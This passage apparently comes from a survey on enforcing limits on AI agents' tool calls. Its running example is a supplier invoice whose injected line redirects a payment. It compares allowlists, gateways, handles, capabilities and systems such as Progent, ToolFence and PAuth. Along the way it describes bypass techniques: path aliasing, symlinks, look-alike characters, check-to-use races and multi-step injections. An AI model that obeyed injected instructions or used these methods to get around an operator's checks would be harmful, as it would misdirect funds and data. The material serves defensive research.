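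ScopeGate rejects a call to a tool that has no entry, but its published procedure does not reject a call when an argument has no list. If the bank later gave `make_payment` an optional `from_account` argument, the model could choose which of the company's accounts to debit without any check on that choice. Such checks have this limitation in general. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

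### Several names for one file

Comparing strings works for A-7731 because that string identifies only one account and the bank uses no other string for that account. String comparison is less reliable for files and web addresses. The relative path `reports/../.env` leads to the same file as `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another, so opening `config.txt` may open `.env`. On a Mac, `.ENV` usually opens `.env` too, because the default file system ignores capitalisation. A web server can redirect a request from a permitted address to a forbidden one.

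Look-alike characters cause a related difficulty. A Cyrillic А looks the same as a Latin A, so a person reading a log could not tell two versions of A-7731 apart. A check against a list of permitted values refuses the Cyrillic version because it is a different string, whereas a list of forbidden values would let it through. A check can also cause trouble if it cleans up a value before comparing it and then passes the original to the tool, which may interpret it differently. Surapani and colleagues recommend converting arguments to a standard form before checking them. The tool then needs to receive that standard form too.

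Even a correctly resolved name can refer to something else by the time the tool uses it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a program checks that `notes.txt` is an ordinary file, an attacker replaces it with a link to the password file, and the program opens the link. The usual remedy, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains, is to get a stable reference to the file itself early on and do everything through that reference, so that changes to the name have no effect.

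*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) applies this remedy to coding agents. Its macOS prototype confines the agent to a sandbox, where the agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate broker. To read a file, the broker follows any links to find the real location, notes the file's internal number, and applies the policy to that location. It then opens the real path one folder at a time, refuses any link it meets, and confirms that the file it reaches has the same number. For web requests, the broker checks each redirect against the policy before following it.

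Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several configurations. With an ordinary allowlist of tools, paths and hosts, 66 succeeded. Adding a sandbox around the agent's commands, as deployed coding agents do, reduced this to 56. The full system let 2 through, blocked 58 and held 14 for a person to review. Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted address, so checking names would not have stopped them.

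Name resolution explains only part of this difference. When Commey removed human approval from the full system, 18 attacks that it had previously stopped succeeded, more than for any other defence he removed. He also wrote both the system and the attacks. But he reports finding eight flaws in his own system while building it, and in seven of them a check approved a name and a later step used something else. In one of these, the rules were case-sensitive when the agent created a new file, so a request to write `.VSCODE/tasks.json` matched no rule. The code editor would later have opened the file as `.vscode/tasks.json` and run its tasks. If someone designing a system around this problem still made the mistake seven times, an operator writing a quick path check will probably make it too.

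Zhou and Zhang state the requirement in a general form. Let $P$ now stand for the approved policy itself and $[\![P]\!]$ for the effects it permits. Let $M(P)$ be the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ the effects that they allow in practice. A mapping $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, for example from "opened `config.txt`" to "read the password file". The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions if

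$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

If $\alpha$ is wrong, the check fails even when the comparison is perfect. A correct $\alpha$ can also become wrong after the operator has finished testing. For example, a supplier might change a tool so that it forwards documents to an outside service. The tool's name and arguments may stay the same, but a call that used to be harmless now discloses data.

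### What ScopeGate's tests establish

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to get an unauthorised call through, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. The attempts included account names with changed capitals, extra spaces, invisible characters or look-alike letters; values of the wrong type; misspelt tool names; odd amounts; and missing idempotency keys.

These attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version. Computers use a value called NaN, for "not a number", for the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or smaller than a number comes out false, so a check that refuses amounts greater than 5,000 lets NaN through. The present version requires the amount to be finite and within the range, which excludes NaN. The bug is a small example of why Saltzer and Schroeder argued for fail-safe defaults, since the fix was to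 test whether an amount is allowed rather than whether it is forbidden.

In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 spent 40 rounds trying to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed 2 harmless ones. The other 9 attempts were malformed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls from two other models.

The results say little about how ScopeGate would perform at a company. Code that compares a value with a one-item list can hardly fail to refuse A-9902, so the 48 attempts mainly show that the code lacks certain known bugs. Its author chose the attempts, and he lists attacks that remain untested, including longer adaptive ones and DNS rebinding, in which a web address leads to a different server after the check. The figure for legitimate calls is weaker still. Even if the 10 calls were a random sample of a company's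 work, which they were not, a result of no refusals would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true refusal rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

The rate in practice will depend mostly on how well the operator's list matches the work, and a test cannot measure that if the same author wrote both the policy and the tasks.

### In the application, at a gateway or in the service

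An operator can put the check in the agent's own application, at a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or in the service that holds the resource. Surapani and colleagues compare six placements and find that checks closer to the resource than to the model are consistently harder to bypass but have less information about the task and the reason for the call.

| Placement | Information usually available | Main weakness |
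|---|---|---|
| Application | The user's request, earlier steps, the arguments | Calls made outside the checked path avoid it |
| Gateway | The agent's identity, the arguments, the service's response | It may lack the task and the source of the arguments |
| Service | The resource and its current state | It often has only the credential to go by |

Mellafe Zuvic says that ScopeGate works equally well in the application or at a gateway, provided every consequential call passes through it, but he tested it only in the application. One of Commey's comparisons shows how much that condition matters. When Commey kept the broker but removed the sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that went around the broker succeeded. The agent's process could then read private keys, open its own network connections and edit the file of approvals.

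AWS recommends using a gateway, a product it also sells. The gateway's rules can refer to the user's role, the tool's arguments and the time of day. A clinic could, for example, let clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. AWS also advises passing the user's identity on to the service, so that the service can apply its own limits instead of treating every call as the agent's. In separate guidance, AWS staff and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describe default refusal at the point where tools run as the most critical pattern for securing agents. They write that "the model is never the control", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

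Some experimental evidence supports the gateway. Millstone and colleagues gave four models 71 office tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for tracking work. The researchers work at the software company Redpanda Data and base their design on its production system. All the agents received written rules about handling data, and some also worked through an enforcement point that checked both requests and responses. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect.

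With rules in the prompt alone, 57.6% of trials failed. The enforcement point reduced this to 0.2%, and forbidden changes fell from 5.5% to none. Weighting each type of scenario equally gave a smaller reduction in failures of 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). A fault in the simulated software affected 116 of the trials in this comparison, but leaving them out barely changed the estimate.

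The written rules mostly changed the agents' final answers. The share containing an exact protected value fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages did little better, with failures in 58.6% of trials on the one model tested. It acted only after the tools had returned their data, too late to prevent exposure or undo a change.

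The share of trials in which another language model judged that the agent had completed its task fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. This drop does not measure mistaken refusals, because the policy was supposed to refuse 10 of the tasks and hold 2 for approval, and none of these counted as complete. The completion rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the enforcement point was meant to narrow the request or the response. It was 90.0% on the tasks that were supposed to pass through unchanged, but there were only 5 of these, too few to show what ordinary users would experience.

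The enforcement point also missed some leaks. In four trials, agents worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent filtered records by a hidden field and learned part of the field's contents from the number of rows returned. Checking each call separately did not prevent these leaks because every request was permitted.

A check in the service is the hardest to bypass, because every route to the resource ends there. AWS's security blog describes how an agent's software can obtain temporary credentials with narrower permissions than its usual ones, which the service then enforces. But a service can enforce only the limits it receives. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential with a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would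 also deliver the summary to Bob. In the invoice case, the bank can refuse A-9902 only if the company has given it a list of payees. If the bank doesn't support such a list, the gateway or the application has to do the check.

Most operators will need more than one of these. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking arguments near the tool, applying resource rules at a gateway, and making a final check in the service. Each extra layer adds another copy of the policy to keep up to date, and a new supplier can't be paid until it is added to every copy.

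### Legitimate work that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed lists is that they block useful work that nobody anticipated. This is more likely with agents than with ordinary software. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives a task, and that it may discover which resource it needs only after looking at intermediate results. For example, an employee might ask the payment agent to settle all the bills from a trade fair, including one from a caterer that a colleague hired the day before. The caterer's account is not on the list, so the agent cannot finish the job, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

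Commey's prototype gives some idea of how much these checks interfere with legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations on a small software project, with 8 requests for approval, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The operations that failed were routine for a programmer, such as creating an isolated Python environment. A long task has more steps at which a refusal can stop it, so even a low refusal rate for single calls can disrupt longer workflows.

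A trial period can help find suppliers missing from the list. AWS suggests running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have refused, and enforcing them once the log looks right. The log would show missing suppliers that the company pays every week, but probably not one it pays only every December. It also needs careful reading, because an attacker's payment during the trial would look like a payment to another missing supplier.

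An agent can sometimes reach the same goal with the permissions it has. Zhou and Zhang express this as looking for a plan $\pi$, among those that achieve the goal well enough, such that

$$A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions the plan needs and $G$ the set already granted. An agent that may not send records to an outside analysis service might be able to analyse them locally. There is no such alternative for the caterer, who has only one account.

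How much the objection matters depends on the work. A company pays a limited set of accounts that changes slowly, and it would want a person to check any request to pay a new one anyway. Someone researching an unfamiliar subject may need dozens of websites that nobody could have listed in advance. An operator who gets tired of refusals may simply permit every website, which again lets anyone who can influence the agent choose which one it uses. Restricting reading less tightly than sending and changing things is a sensible compromise, but Noma's demonstration on GitHub showed that reading can be the harmful step. Even for payments, the company needs a procedure for adding new accounts, such as the caterer's, that text in an invoice cannot bypass.

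## Replacing resource names with fixed mappings and handles

The company needs a check on `to_account` only because its payment tool takes an account number from the model. A developer can remove that argument from the tool. The line in V-104's invoice may still lead the model to treat A-9902 as the supplier's new account, but the model cannot pass that number to the tool. Removing the argument matters because, as Mellafe Zuvic writes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, software that accepts a well-formed amount or destination from the model as sufficient authority has "delegated the authorization decision to an untrusted parser".

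### Taking the value from the session

Some arguments have only one proper value for a given user. The payment tool might require a `from_account` argument that specifies which of the company's own accounts to debit, and the employee's department determines the account. The application can use the employee's login to look up the department's account and add it after the model has written the call. The developer therefore deletes `from_account` from the schema given to the model.

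*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) applies this approach to messages between agents. L3M is a runtime, the software that runs agents and carries out their tool calls. Its tool for sending a message has no "from" argument. The host computer fills in the sender, the time and the message's identifier, so an agent cannot pose as another agent, even if something it has read tells it to. One of L3M's tools for building software lets the agent run a build script that a person has approved, but not pass the script any arguments. The host records a fingerprint of the script's exact contents when the person approves it, and any later edit cancels the approval.

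This works only if the session determines a single value. An employee who manages two departments' budgets has two possible accounts. Many agents also log in to a service with one account for all employees, so the service can identify the agent but not the employee who made the request. The session also doesn't determine which supplier to pay, because the same employee pays many.

### Looking up the account in a table

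For the payee, the tool can accept a business identifier, such as the supplier number V-104, and the payment service then finds A-7731 in the company's register. If the model writes A-9902 in the supplier field, the service finds no supplier with that number and refuses the payment.

Unlike a list of permitted accounts, the table also fixes which account belongs to V-104. The model still chooses which supplier to name for the bill, so it can write V-233 instead and send the money to that supplier's account.

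*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), another runtime, uses such tables for remote services. The operator registers each service with its address and credentials. The model can choose only among the registered identifiers and cannot supply its own web address or credentials. Just before each call, the runtime confirms that the registry entry has not changed since it authorised the call, which addresses the gap between check and use.

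Agent libOS also shows how many features a flexible tool may have to lose. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, accepts so many options and settings that a caller who controls its arguments can indirectly choose a program to run or a place to send code. Agent libOS replaces the command line with a fixed set of operations on one repository. An agent can send code only to destinations already in that repository's configuration. It cannot copy a new repository from the internet, add a destination or pass arbitrary arguments.

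### Paying an invoice by its handle

The employee asked the agent to pay a particular bill, so the tool can ask for the bill instead of the supplier. Suppose V-104 uploads its invoice through its own login on the company's supplier website. The intake software creates a record that links the invoice to V-104 and to the purchase order for 1,840 euros, and gives the agent a handle for that record. The agent's call is then very short:

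```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice": "inv_5c19" }
}
```

The payment service does the rest:

```text
bill     = handles[session]["inv_5c19"]    refuse if absent

refuse if already paid
supplier = bill.supplier                   V-104
account  = register[supplier]              A-7731, refuse if absent
amount   = bill.purchase_order.amount      1840
pay(account, amount), then mark the bill as paid
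```

The model may read the PDF and summarise it for the employee, but the handle is the only thing it writes that affects the payment. The company's records supply the rest of the payment details. This also prevents the overpayment and repeated payments that ScopeGate's fixed ceiling allowed.

Security now depends largely on where the intake software gets its data. If it took the supplier number or the amount from the PDF, whoever wrote the PDF would control those values in the record. V-104's login and the company's purchase order don't depend on the PDF's contents. A bill that arrives by email comes with neither, so someone has to match it to a purchase order before the agent gets a handle.

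The developer also has to remove the agent's access to `make_payment`. If both tools remain available, an attacker can inject instructions to call the old one.

### Three ways the payment can still go wrong

**The agent picks the wrong valid handle.** Suppose the session also holds `inv_77b2`, a bill from V-233 for 6,300 euros that the purchasing department disputes. V-104's invoice could contain an instruction to pay the disputed bill first. If the agent follows it, the service pays, because the handle is valid and V-233 has a registered account. Long, random handles would not help, because the agent has to know which handle goes with which bill. The company can instead issue handles only for the bills that the employee selected, so that the agent cannot pay any others.

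An attacker might alter the supplier table by posing as V-104 and persuading a clerk to change its registered account to A-9902. The agent then sends the correct handle and the service looks up the correct supplier, but the money goes to the attacker. *Agenra* acknowledges the same weakness in its own lookups, where a compromised directory can return a wrong address and a correctly working monitor will follow it. Handles can make the fraud harder to spot, because the agent's log contains only `inv_5c19` and an employee reviewing the payment may see only V-104's name. The payment service should therefore log the account it found and show a reviewer when that account last changed.

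**The supplier has no entry.** The caterer from the trade fair isn't in the register, so the service refuses to pay. With `make_payment`, an employee could have checked the account number and approved that one call. `pay_invoice` has no argument for the account number, so approving the call wouldn't help, and someone has to enrol the caterer first.

### Agenra's lookups and quotas

Agenra combines handles with rules about where a resource may come from. In its main example, an agent must take the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and email her the result once. The application stores every tool result in a form that cannot change and gives the agent a handle for it. To send the email, the agent supplies one handle for the body and one for the recipient. The software retrieves the stored values itself, so the agent cannot claim to send the public summary while submitting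 the private report.

Nobody has entered Alice's address when the task begins. The policy instead specifies how to obtain it:

```text
resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
```

This creates an empty slot called `target`, which only the `destination` field of a successful, designated directory lookup can fill. While the slot is empty, it authorises no email. A document presented as a directory entry has no effect on it. If a later lookup returns the same address, nothing changes, but a different or malformed address closes the slot for the rest of the task. An attacker who alters the directory between two lookups therefore stops the email instead of redirecting it, although one who altered it before the task began still gets the email.

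Both the user's and the application's permission lists must also allow the send, and each permission has a quota. Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. This prevents a duplicate when the mail server sends a message but reports an error. It also means Alice gets no email if the server was down, unless someone grants another attempt.

Quotas make policy changes risky, because widening a permission can block a job that used to work. Suppose an agent may pay V-233 once and V-104 once, and the monitor always uses the first permission on the list that fits. The company then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays V-104 first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover V-233. The change also lets the agent pay V-104 twice.

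*Agenra* separates these two faults. Let $\mathrm{Adm}(R)$ be the set of call sequences that rules $R$ admit, let $R'$ be the revised rules, and let $F$ be the set of forbidden sequences. The revision preserves existing work if

$$\mathrm{Adm}(R) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(R'),$$

and it is safe if

$$\mathrm{Adm}(R') \cap F = \varnothing.$$

Neither condition implies the other. Raising a quota from one payment to two preserves every old sequence, but it also permits a second payment to V-104.

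### What Agenra's proofs and tests cover

Agenra's monitor is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The proofs show that every call the monitor admits had permission and enough quota on both lists, that a filled slot got its value from the designated lookup, and that a closed slot never reopens. They also show that, for certain kinds of policy change, every previously admitted sequence of calls is still admitted. The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time.

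The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates the policy, links each handle to its stored value and runs the tool. They also assume that the directory is correct and that each tool does only what its description declares. They therefore do not establish that each handle leads to the right value, which is what makes handles useful. Only Python objects within a single process separate the agent from the monitor, so an agent that could run arbitrary Python in that process could get past them.

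Proofs cannot supply a missing rule either. The first policy for the report task let the agent send Alice any text with a public label, including text from an untrusted source. Its developers then added a rule that the message body must come from the step that extracts the report's public fields. An agent could still run an attacker's text through that step unless another rule prevented it.

The researchers wrote 51 policy revisions to test their checks. The checks certified all 21 revisions that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something. They also certified a real change in which the makers of Dyad, an app builder, raised an agent's quota of free messages from five to ten. In a small model of supplier payments, no sequence of up to four calls included a forbidden payment until the permissions were widened. Searching every sequence becomes slow as tasks grow. For the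 report task, the search took 0.8 seconds with six events and 154 seconds with eight.

Trials with language models provide less evidence about Agenra. The researchers had two open models, Qwen and Hermes, try to deliver the report in the presence of an injected request to send the raw version. The models ran with no guard, with a check the researchers wrote by hand for this task, or with Agenra.

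| Result over 20 attacked trials | Qwen | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw report sent, no guard | 15 | 1 |
| Raw report sent, hand-written check | 0 | 0 |
| Raw report sent, Agenra | 0 | 0 |
| Report delivered properly, each of the three set-ups | 5 | 10 |

The hand-written check blocked the attacks just as well, so these trials give no reason to prefer a policy language for a single task. Without an attack, both models delivered the report every time. Under attack they delivered it much less often, even without a guard, so the guards did not cause the drop. When the attacker could adapt over three attempts, Hermes with Agenra delivered none of 15 reports. In separate trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so Agenra could not lower the success rate. The developers added the rule about the body's source after all of these trials.

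### Tokens and capabilities in two runtimes

L3M ties authority to the code of each tool. When an agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each kind of access the agent has, such as access to its own folders or to a list of websites. Every operation that touches a file or the network requires a token as an argument. The token is a value inside the program, so the model cannot produce one by writing text. Only one module can create each kind of token, and an automatic check rejects any program that creates one elsewhere. If a tool has no network token, code in it that makes a web request will not compile. The runtime also hides a tool from the model if the agent lacks the tokens the tool needs.

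The model still chooses names within a token's limits. To fetch a page, it writes a web address, and the tool checks that the token lists the site. Eisenach and colleagues say that a hijacked model can do damage within its grant. A network token that lists the bank's website would let a payment tool reach every account at the bank. To protect V-104's payment, a developer would have to define a token for payments that carries the account, or put the account behind a handle.

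Agent libOS keeps capabilities as records in the runtime. Each record specifies a resource, the permitted operations, who holds the capability and, if the operator wishes, an expiry date and a limit on the number of uses. Zhang assumes that an attacker may know every file path and identifier in the system, but this knowledge gives no access because the runtime checks for a matching capability on every operation. *AgentCap* (2026) issues its tokens later in the process, each for a proposed call and only after checking the policy and the sources of the call's arguments.

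In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and refused no action that it should have allowed. A simple wrapper that exposed the tools directly carried out 29 actions, 20 of which were unauthorised. The wrapper lacked the checks by design, and scripts chose the calls, so the comparison mainly confirms that the checks work on the cases Zhang wrote. A real model then completed all 12 workflows safely. In three of them, it had to give a customer one partial refund and ignore an instruction injected into the customer's request. The model's connection to the shop had no command for cancelling an order and did not accept arbitrary web addresses. Twelve successes with one model are encouraging, but a system that failed one time in ten would still succeed 12 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

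L3M's experiments measured how much the limits hindered the agent and included no attacks. Claude Opus 5 attempted 37 command-line tasks, three times each. The researchers compared a shell with tools whose effects L3M can undo or whose reach is limited by a token. A shell accepts any command as text, so it is about as far as a tool can get from a fixed set of handles.

| Set-up | Tasks solved within three attempts |
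|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with limited tools, including ones the agent writes | 27.0% |
| L3M with limited tools only | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues emphasise that the limited tools achieved about two thirds of what the shell did, but an operator may care more about the third that was lost. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell has other causes, since the researchers had not tuned L3M's prompts and Claude Code's shell could use the network. With only 37 tasks, it is also uncertain how much performance is lost by removing the shell.

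### How close a handle comes to a capability

The handle `inv_5c19` is only text, so it isn't a capability by itself, but it can work like a Unix file descriptor, the small number a program uses for a file it has opened. The operating system keeps a separate table of open files for each program, and the number has no meaning without that table. If the payment service keeps a separate table of handles for each session, invented handles and handles stolen from other sessions will fail, so the agent can refer only to what the session already permits.

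*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, proposes that an agent request a capability for a task and attach the capability's identifier to every call. This is further from a capability design because each call would still contain a file path. If the capability covered a whole folder of quarterly reports, injected text could still choose which report the agent reads. During the proposed transition, a server would also apply the old, broad permissions to any call without a capability, so an attacker could get those permissions by making the agent leave the identifier out.

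Even a separate table for each session does less than Hardy's remedy, which kept the customer's authority separate from the compiler's. In the invoice case, the model uses the same table whether it is acting on the employee's request or on the attacker's line. The attacker has no handles, but the attacker's text can get the model to use the employee's, as with V-233's disputed bill. To keep the employee's authority out of the attacker's reach, the developer has to make sure that any component that reads the attacker's text has no handles.

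L3M's tools make such a split possible. In an example from Eisenach and colleagues, an agent that sorts bug reports never reads the web page where a stranger describes the bug. A small program gives the page to a fresh agent with no access to files or the network and asks it one question. The program reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the first agent. If the timing reveals nothing more, the page can convey at most

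$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

per call. The company could ask in the same way whether V-104's PDF matches its purchase order. An attacker could still turn a "no" into a "yes", but could not tell the paying agent about V-233's bill.

The drawback is that almost every job needs its own tool. `pay_invoice` cannot pay a deposit before the bill arrives, pay in instalments or return an overpayment, so a developer would have to write tools for these and decide which records each one trusts. *Agenra* needed 79 lines of connecting code and 37 lines of declarations for the report task alone, and nobody has studied how easily other developers can write such policies. A company that pays hundreds of approved bills a month can justify the work, but a programmer's agent may need an unfamiliar command every few minutes, and nobody can prepare a tool for each one in advance.

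## Deriving the permitted resources from the user's request

A fixed list has to cover every task the agent might receive. The company's agent may have to pay V-104 today and V-233 next week, so both accounts stay on the list all the time. If $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ are the scopes of the tasks that employees will request, the operator's rules $P$ must satisfy

$$P \supseteq T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \cdots,$$

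and during the first task an attacker can aim for anything that the other tasks need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of an agent that can send email. It needs that tool when the user asks it to update Alice, but when the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the same tool is a way for data to leak.

An operator can't list every permitted value, because some don't exist when the operator writes the rules. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance". The amount isn't known until the bank returns the balance.

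The user's request contains much of the missing information, and it arrives before the agent opens any untrusted document. A separate component can turn the request $u$ into an estimate of the task scope, $\hat{T}(u)$, and the enforcement point can then allow only calls in

$$K \cap P \cap \hat{T}(u),$$

where $K$ is again the set of calls that the credentials permit. The estimate can be wrong in two ways. Calls in $\hat{T}(u) \setminus T$ are available to an attacker although the task doesn't need them, and calls in $T \setminus \hat{T}(u)$ are legitimate work that the agent can't do.

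### Progent's rules

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and gives a condition on the arguments. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a text pattern, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". For V-104's invoice, the rules might be as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

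```text
forbid make_payment
  when { not (to_account in ["A-7731", "A-4420"]) }

allow make_payment
  when { to_account == "A-7731" and amount_eur == 1840 }
```

A-4420 is V-233's registered account. Progent checks rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default, it returns the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's task so that the agent can continue.

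The first rule blocks the payment to A-9902. The second blocks a payment to V-233 and the 4,900-euro payment to V-104 that ScopeGate's fixed ceiling allowed. It would still let the agent pay V-104 the 1,840 euros twice, because a condition covers only the arguments of a single call and Progent doesn't count earlier calls.

The operator writes the first rule once, in what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, which applies to every task. Progent checks the generic policy first, and checks the task's own rules only if the generic policy has neither allowed nor forbidden the call. If the operator wrote the first rule as "allow payments to registered accounts", Progent would therefore skip the narrower second rule for those payments, and text in the invoice could again redirect the money to V-233.

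A language model writes the second rule from the tool descriptions and the user's query. Neither contains the account number A-7731, because the employee only asked to pay V-104. The application has to look up V-104 in the register and give the model the entry, or offer a tool that accepts supplier numbers. Otherwise, the model can only allow payments to any account, which leaves the destination unrestricted, or omit the payment tool, which prevents the payment.

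Progent can also revise the rules as the agent works. A model first decides, without seeing the result, whether the latest tool call could matter to the policy. If so, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. Progent automatically applies revisions that only remove permissions and requires approval for all others.

### What Progent stopped in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while tool results contain an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o served both as the agent and as the policy writer. The revised version of the paper gives these attack success rates:

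| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never revised | 2.5% |
| Revisions on, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the policy written before the agent had read anything. Revisions to the policy reduced the attack success rate further, even though Progent approved every request for more access, because they also narrowed permissions. For example, a revision could restrict messages to one recipient once the agent had learned who that was. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

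The last row assumes a reviewer who never grants unrestricted use of the payment tool and always rejects a malicious address, which real reviewers will not always do. The researchers also excluded two attacks that persuade the agent to book a different but genuine hotel, because any policy that permits hotel bookings also permits those calls. Their generic policy let the agent use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, so the AgentDojo result is more about harmful actions than harmful reading.

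On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of work, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% without any generic policy. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. The policy writer could rely only on those descriptions, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have done better without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the rules stopped every attack.

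The result also depended on which model wrote the rules, although attack success stayed below 5% with every model tested. Agents that resisted injection fairly well on their own still benefited. For Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Attacks that directly told the policy writer to permit more tools raised Progent's rate only slightly, even when every widening of the policy was approved.

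### Tying each argument to the request

*ToolFence* states more explicitly where each argument's value may come from. Before the agent starts, an isolated model reads the authenticated request and the operator-controlled tool schemas. It lists the tools the task needs and limits the number of uses. It also gives every argument one of three bindings: the value must match something in the request or in a trusted record, it must come from a particular field in a particular tool's output, or the agent may choose it freely.

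For the invoice, `amount_eur` would have to equal the 1,840 in the request, and `to_account` would have to equal the register's entry. The agent could write the payment reference itself. It could make only one payment.

The model that writes this plan can't label a dangerous tool as harmless, because the software takes each tool's effect from the operator's records. For any action with an effect, the model must also point to the words in the request that justify it. For example, "Book a flight" doesn't justify reserving a hotel. The software checks that the words the model points to are in the request.

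A deterministic monitor then checks every call. It keeps its records as a Petri net, a standard way of modelling processes in which a step can happen only when the required tokens are in place. For a proposed call $c$, a permission $\gamma$ and the current state $\mu$, the condition is

$$g(c,\gamma,\mu) = \text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa^{\text{free}}_\gamma > 0).$$

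The monitor allows a call only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the permission, every argument satisfies its binding, and at least one use remains. It reserves that use in the same step as the check. If the bank doesn't confirm whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved, so the agent can't pay again by retrying. Text from the invoice can supply a value where a binding calls for one, but it never creates a permission.

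*ToolFence* reports tests on four benchmarks. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, the results were as follows.

| Benchmark and main attack | Attack success without ToolFence | With ToolFence | Tasks completed when not attacked, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
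| ASB: tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| AgentLAB: attacks over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

The AgentLAB figure is the most worrying. The attackers in AgentLAB spread their instructions over several emails, files and calendar entries, so that each step seems to follow naturally from the last. When the agent needs a permission missing from the plan, ToolFence uses an isolated model to decide whether to add it. That model sometimes approved a permission that was too broad because the harmful step appeared necessary.

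In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing this route for adding permissions, which left a plan based on the request alone, reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed without any defence. Attack success hardly changed. When the checks on argument values were removed instead, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, so a list of permitted tools was a poor substitute for checking the arguments the agent passed to them.

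The researchers also counted how many unauthorised calls got through as they added checks one at a time. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, checking only the tool let through 89.3%, and adding checks on the source of each value, the stage and the number of uses reduced this to 6.0%. The size of each reduction partly reflects the test set, to which the researchers had added repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage. All five calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, so no policy derived from the request could block them.

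The checks made tasks take 1.63 times as long on average, or 10.3 seconds instead of 6.3.

### Natural-language slices

With Progent and ToolFence, the bank still has to rely on the company's software to check the call. In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, the bank and the other services involved check calls themselves. The user signs the text of the task, and every service receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code then keeps only the parts that determine the call that service should expect, along with any conditions on it. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice.

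For the invoice, the bank's slice might be:

```text
let supplier = register.lookup("V-104")
assert supplier is not None
bank.make_payment(supplier.account, 1840)
```

The bank doesn't have V-104's account number, but it is given the source the number must come from. When the agent queries the register, the register signs its answer together with a record of the query that produced it. The agent passes this signed "envelope" to the bank, which checks the signature, works out the account from the slice and compares it with the account in the call. An attacker-controlled agent can't forge the register's signature, so it can't pass off A-9902 as the result of the lookup.

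The same method covers amounts that nobody knows in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance exceeds 1,000 dollars. If Citi's envelope shows a balance of 1,200 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 300 dollars. Chase asks the user about a payment of 301 dollars or a payment to another recipient.

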